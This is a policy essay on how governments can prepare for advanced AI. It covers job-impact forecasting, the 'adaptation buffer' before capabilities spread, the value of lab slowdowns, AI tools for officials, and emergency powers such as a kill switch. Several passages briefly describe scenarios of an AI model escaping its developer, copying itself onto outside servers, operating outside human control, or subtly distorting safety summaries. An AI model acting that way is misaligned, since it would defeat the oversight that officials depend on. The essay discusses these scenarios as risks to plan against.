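Leicht would protect the political setting first. He wants researchers to predict how AI will affect jobs, and to involve political parties and unions early, because early, sensible proposals can prevent worse ones. He also wants more countries to have access to advanced AI, so that fewer governments feel cornered. Finally, he wants officials to get good information about AI, partly by bringing people who understand it into government. The first two recommendations mainly protect coordination capacity, and the last protects reasoning capacity.

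Better-informed officials would help whichever view is right. Softening job losses might make voters less alarmed, but little would be lost, because job losses have not yet led to a major American law on advanced AI. Wider access is the most doubtful recommendation. Leicht suggests competitive open-source models as one way to provide it, but criminals could use those too. Access through a developer's own servers is safer because the developer can withdraw it, but a nervous government would find it less reassuring for the same reason.

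Leicht thinks detailed policy for superintelligence is premature because nobody knows how such systems will work, what dangers they will pose or what governments will be able to do when they arrive. He says earlier proposals were easy to misinterpret and mostly proved inapplicable. He also expects politicians to consider measures on the right scale only after human-level AI is in wide use.

Rules drafted only after a shock may come too late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, are feasible only if people start before AI greatly accelerates research. In the paper's thought experiment, the past century happens ten times faster, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have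 been quite different and much riskier.

Some rules could still work if they came late. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US government could require American companies to slow development with almost no preparation. An agreement with China would take longer, because each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing talks between the two governments to prepare verification measures.

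Leicht's objection is strongest against rules that depend on technical details, such as which tests a superintelligent system must pass. It is much weaker against a legal power to demand a company's records, or against training inspectors, since both would be useful under almost any later rules. CNAS (2025), another think tank, recommends building general abilities like these, including detecting new risks, adapting policy quickly and responding to incidents. The case for waiting has also weakened since Leicht wrote in March 2025, because governments have seen models attack real companies and know more about what they would be regulating.

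### Buying time

Institutions have some time to prepare before a new AI ability spreads. The first model with the ability is usually expensive and under its developer's control, but others can soon copy the ability much more cheaply. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for instance by helping power companies improve their security or stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer: developers can delay the release of open models, and better forecasts can let people start preparing before any model has the ability.

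The buffer for hacking is short. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models trailed closed models by four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI also found that an open model could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. Institutions can install many updates in six months, but a hospital can't replace its old scanners that quickly.

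Slowing the leading companies could shorten the buffer. If they took three months longer to develop an ability while open developers continued at the old pace, the buffer would shrink by three months. It would stay the same only if the open developers depended on copying the leaders and slowed down too. Giving defenders access before a wider release is a more reliable way to gain time.

Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI takeover, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself. A dangerous model might also escape from its developer before anyone else had a copy, leaving no buffer. Governments that need more time would then have to delay the first dangerous model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's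 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The delays that companies have proposed are short compared with the years institutions may need. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for Anthropic's six-week training delay and for waiting periods, during which a company does not use its new model to improve the next one. In the earlier recovery model, institutions regain half of their remaining lost capacity every two years. The last column uses this model to calculate the share of lost capacity they would regain during a delay of t years, which is 1 − 2^(−t/2).

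| Measure | Estimated delay | Lost capacity regained |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | 0.2–0.3% |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2–4 weeks | 1–3% |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | 2–5 months | 6–13% |
| Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | 10 years | 97% |

The first three delays are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. For the waiting periods, the lower figure is the delay before AI can fully automate AI research, and the higher is the delay before it can do nearly all white-collar work. The waits have more effect than the six-week delay partly because they recur with each new model. The last row is based on an AI Futures Project proposal to postpone superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. The 2030 date is only an assumption for comparison.

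In an earlier example, institutions needed four years to recover but had only three. That one-year shortfall is more than twice the longest delay Lifland expects from 60–90-day waits. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Anthropic's models remain once AI starts improving itself, and six such waits would total only 12 weeks.

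Lifland views the wait more favourably, partly because it lets a company practise slowing down, but he thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He doubts that the United States could slow down for that long without an agreement with China, because its lead is much shorter.

Extra time helps on both views, since institutions can use it to repair damage or apply what they have learned. But models already on sale would keep displacing workers and helping criminals during a delay. People would also have to maintain their preparations, which Canada failed to do in the 17 years between SARS and COVID-19.

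### AI tools for governments

Governments can also gain time by working faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for reasoning and negotiation now, and removing bureaucratic obstacles that keep officials from using advanced AI.

Britain has tried several such tools. In May 2025 its government reported that an AI program called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation into nearly the same themes as officials had. In another trial, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. For a team of 40, that would equal about two extra people, but a separate evaluation at the business department found no firm evidence that Copilot made staff more productive. Both Copilot trials used models from 2024, so current models might do much better. The government's 2026 trial of AI on its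 own networks is more recent evidence that such tools can help.

The evidence on forecasting comes mostly from outside government. In summer 2025 an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, an international forecasting contest. This suggests AI could help officials estimate how soon a new AI ability will appear. But contest questions have answers within months, and a government preparing for dangerous AI needs forecasts of events that may be years away and have never happened.

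These tools also create a new weakness. Bernardi and colleagues raise the possibility that AI's work could become so hard for people to check that they would have to rely on AI auditors. If a ministry used a company's model to summarise that company's safety reports, a fault in the model could distort the summary. Checking it with a second model might not reveal the distortion if both models had the same fault. Officials might also hesitate to order an emergency halt if it could disable the tool they were using to manage the emergency.

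Governments can reduce this dependence by using models from several developers and practising how to work without AI. They could also run an older open model on their own computers. AISI notes that providers cannot change or withdraw an open model once someone has a copy. The older model would be less capable than the newest systems, but it could still sort incident reports while officials switched those systems off.

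### Emergency plans and powers

Some decisions would have to be made within hours. A report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords called for similar powers in September 2026, including an AI "kill switch". The critics in Kelly's article also want British firms to rely less on foreign technology. A British order could cut off access to a model in Britain, but could not by itself shut down American servers.

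China listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan in February 2025, according to The Strategist, and its guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. The United States has no comparable federal plan for a system that becomes dangerously capable. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report incidents, but that "reporting is not response". Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little research covers what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control.

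A basic plan for responding to dangerous AI would set out who can order a halt, which data centres to disconnect first and how officials will communicate if networks fail. It would cost little, so it is worth having even if disruption turns out to strengthen institutions. But somebody has to practise it and fix what goes wrong. Britain held a pandemic exercise in 2016 and mostly failed to fix the problems it exposed.

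Emergency powers are riskier than plans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that such measures have serious drawbacks and need a strong justification. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, and even military confrontation, even though governments can track enriched uranium. Governments could similarly track the large data centres that train the most advanced AI models, but controlling everyone who can run a smaller model would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers.

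Governments have misused emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015 and within weeks used it to put climate activists under house arrest. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and parliament then made several of the powers permanent. Authorities can misapply even a law drafted in advance. British prosecutors reviewed more than 200 charges brought under the Coronavirus Act in its first year and found that all of them were wrong.

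The hardest part of writing an emergency law for AI is deciding when its powers apply. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. A government that waited for harm on that scale would act too late to stop an escaped model. It could act sooner if the law applied whenever a model copied itself onto outside servers, but officials could then more easily exaggerate a minor incident. One safeguard would be to limit the first order to named companies and 72 hours, and require court approval for any extension.

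Legislators are more likely to include such limits if they write the law before an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Several of its surveillance powers were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, and some lasted until 2020. An expiry date therefore offers little protection if legislators can renew the powers with a routine vote.
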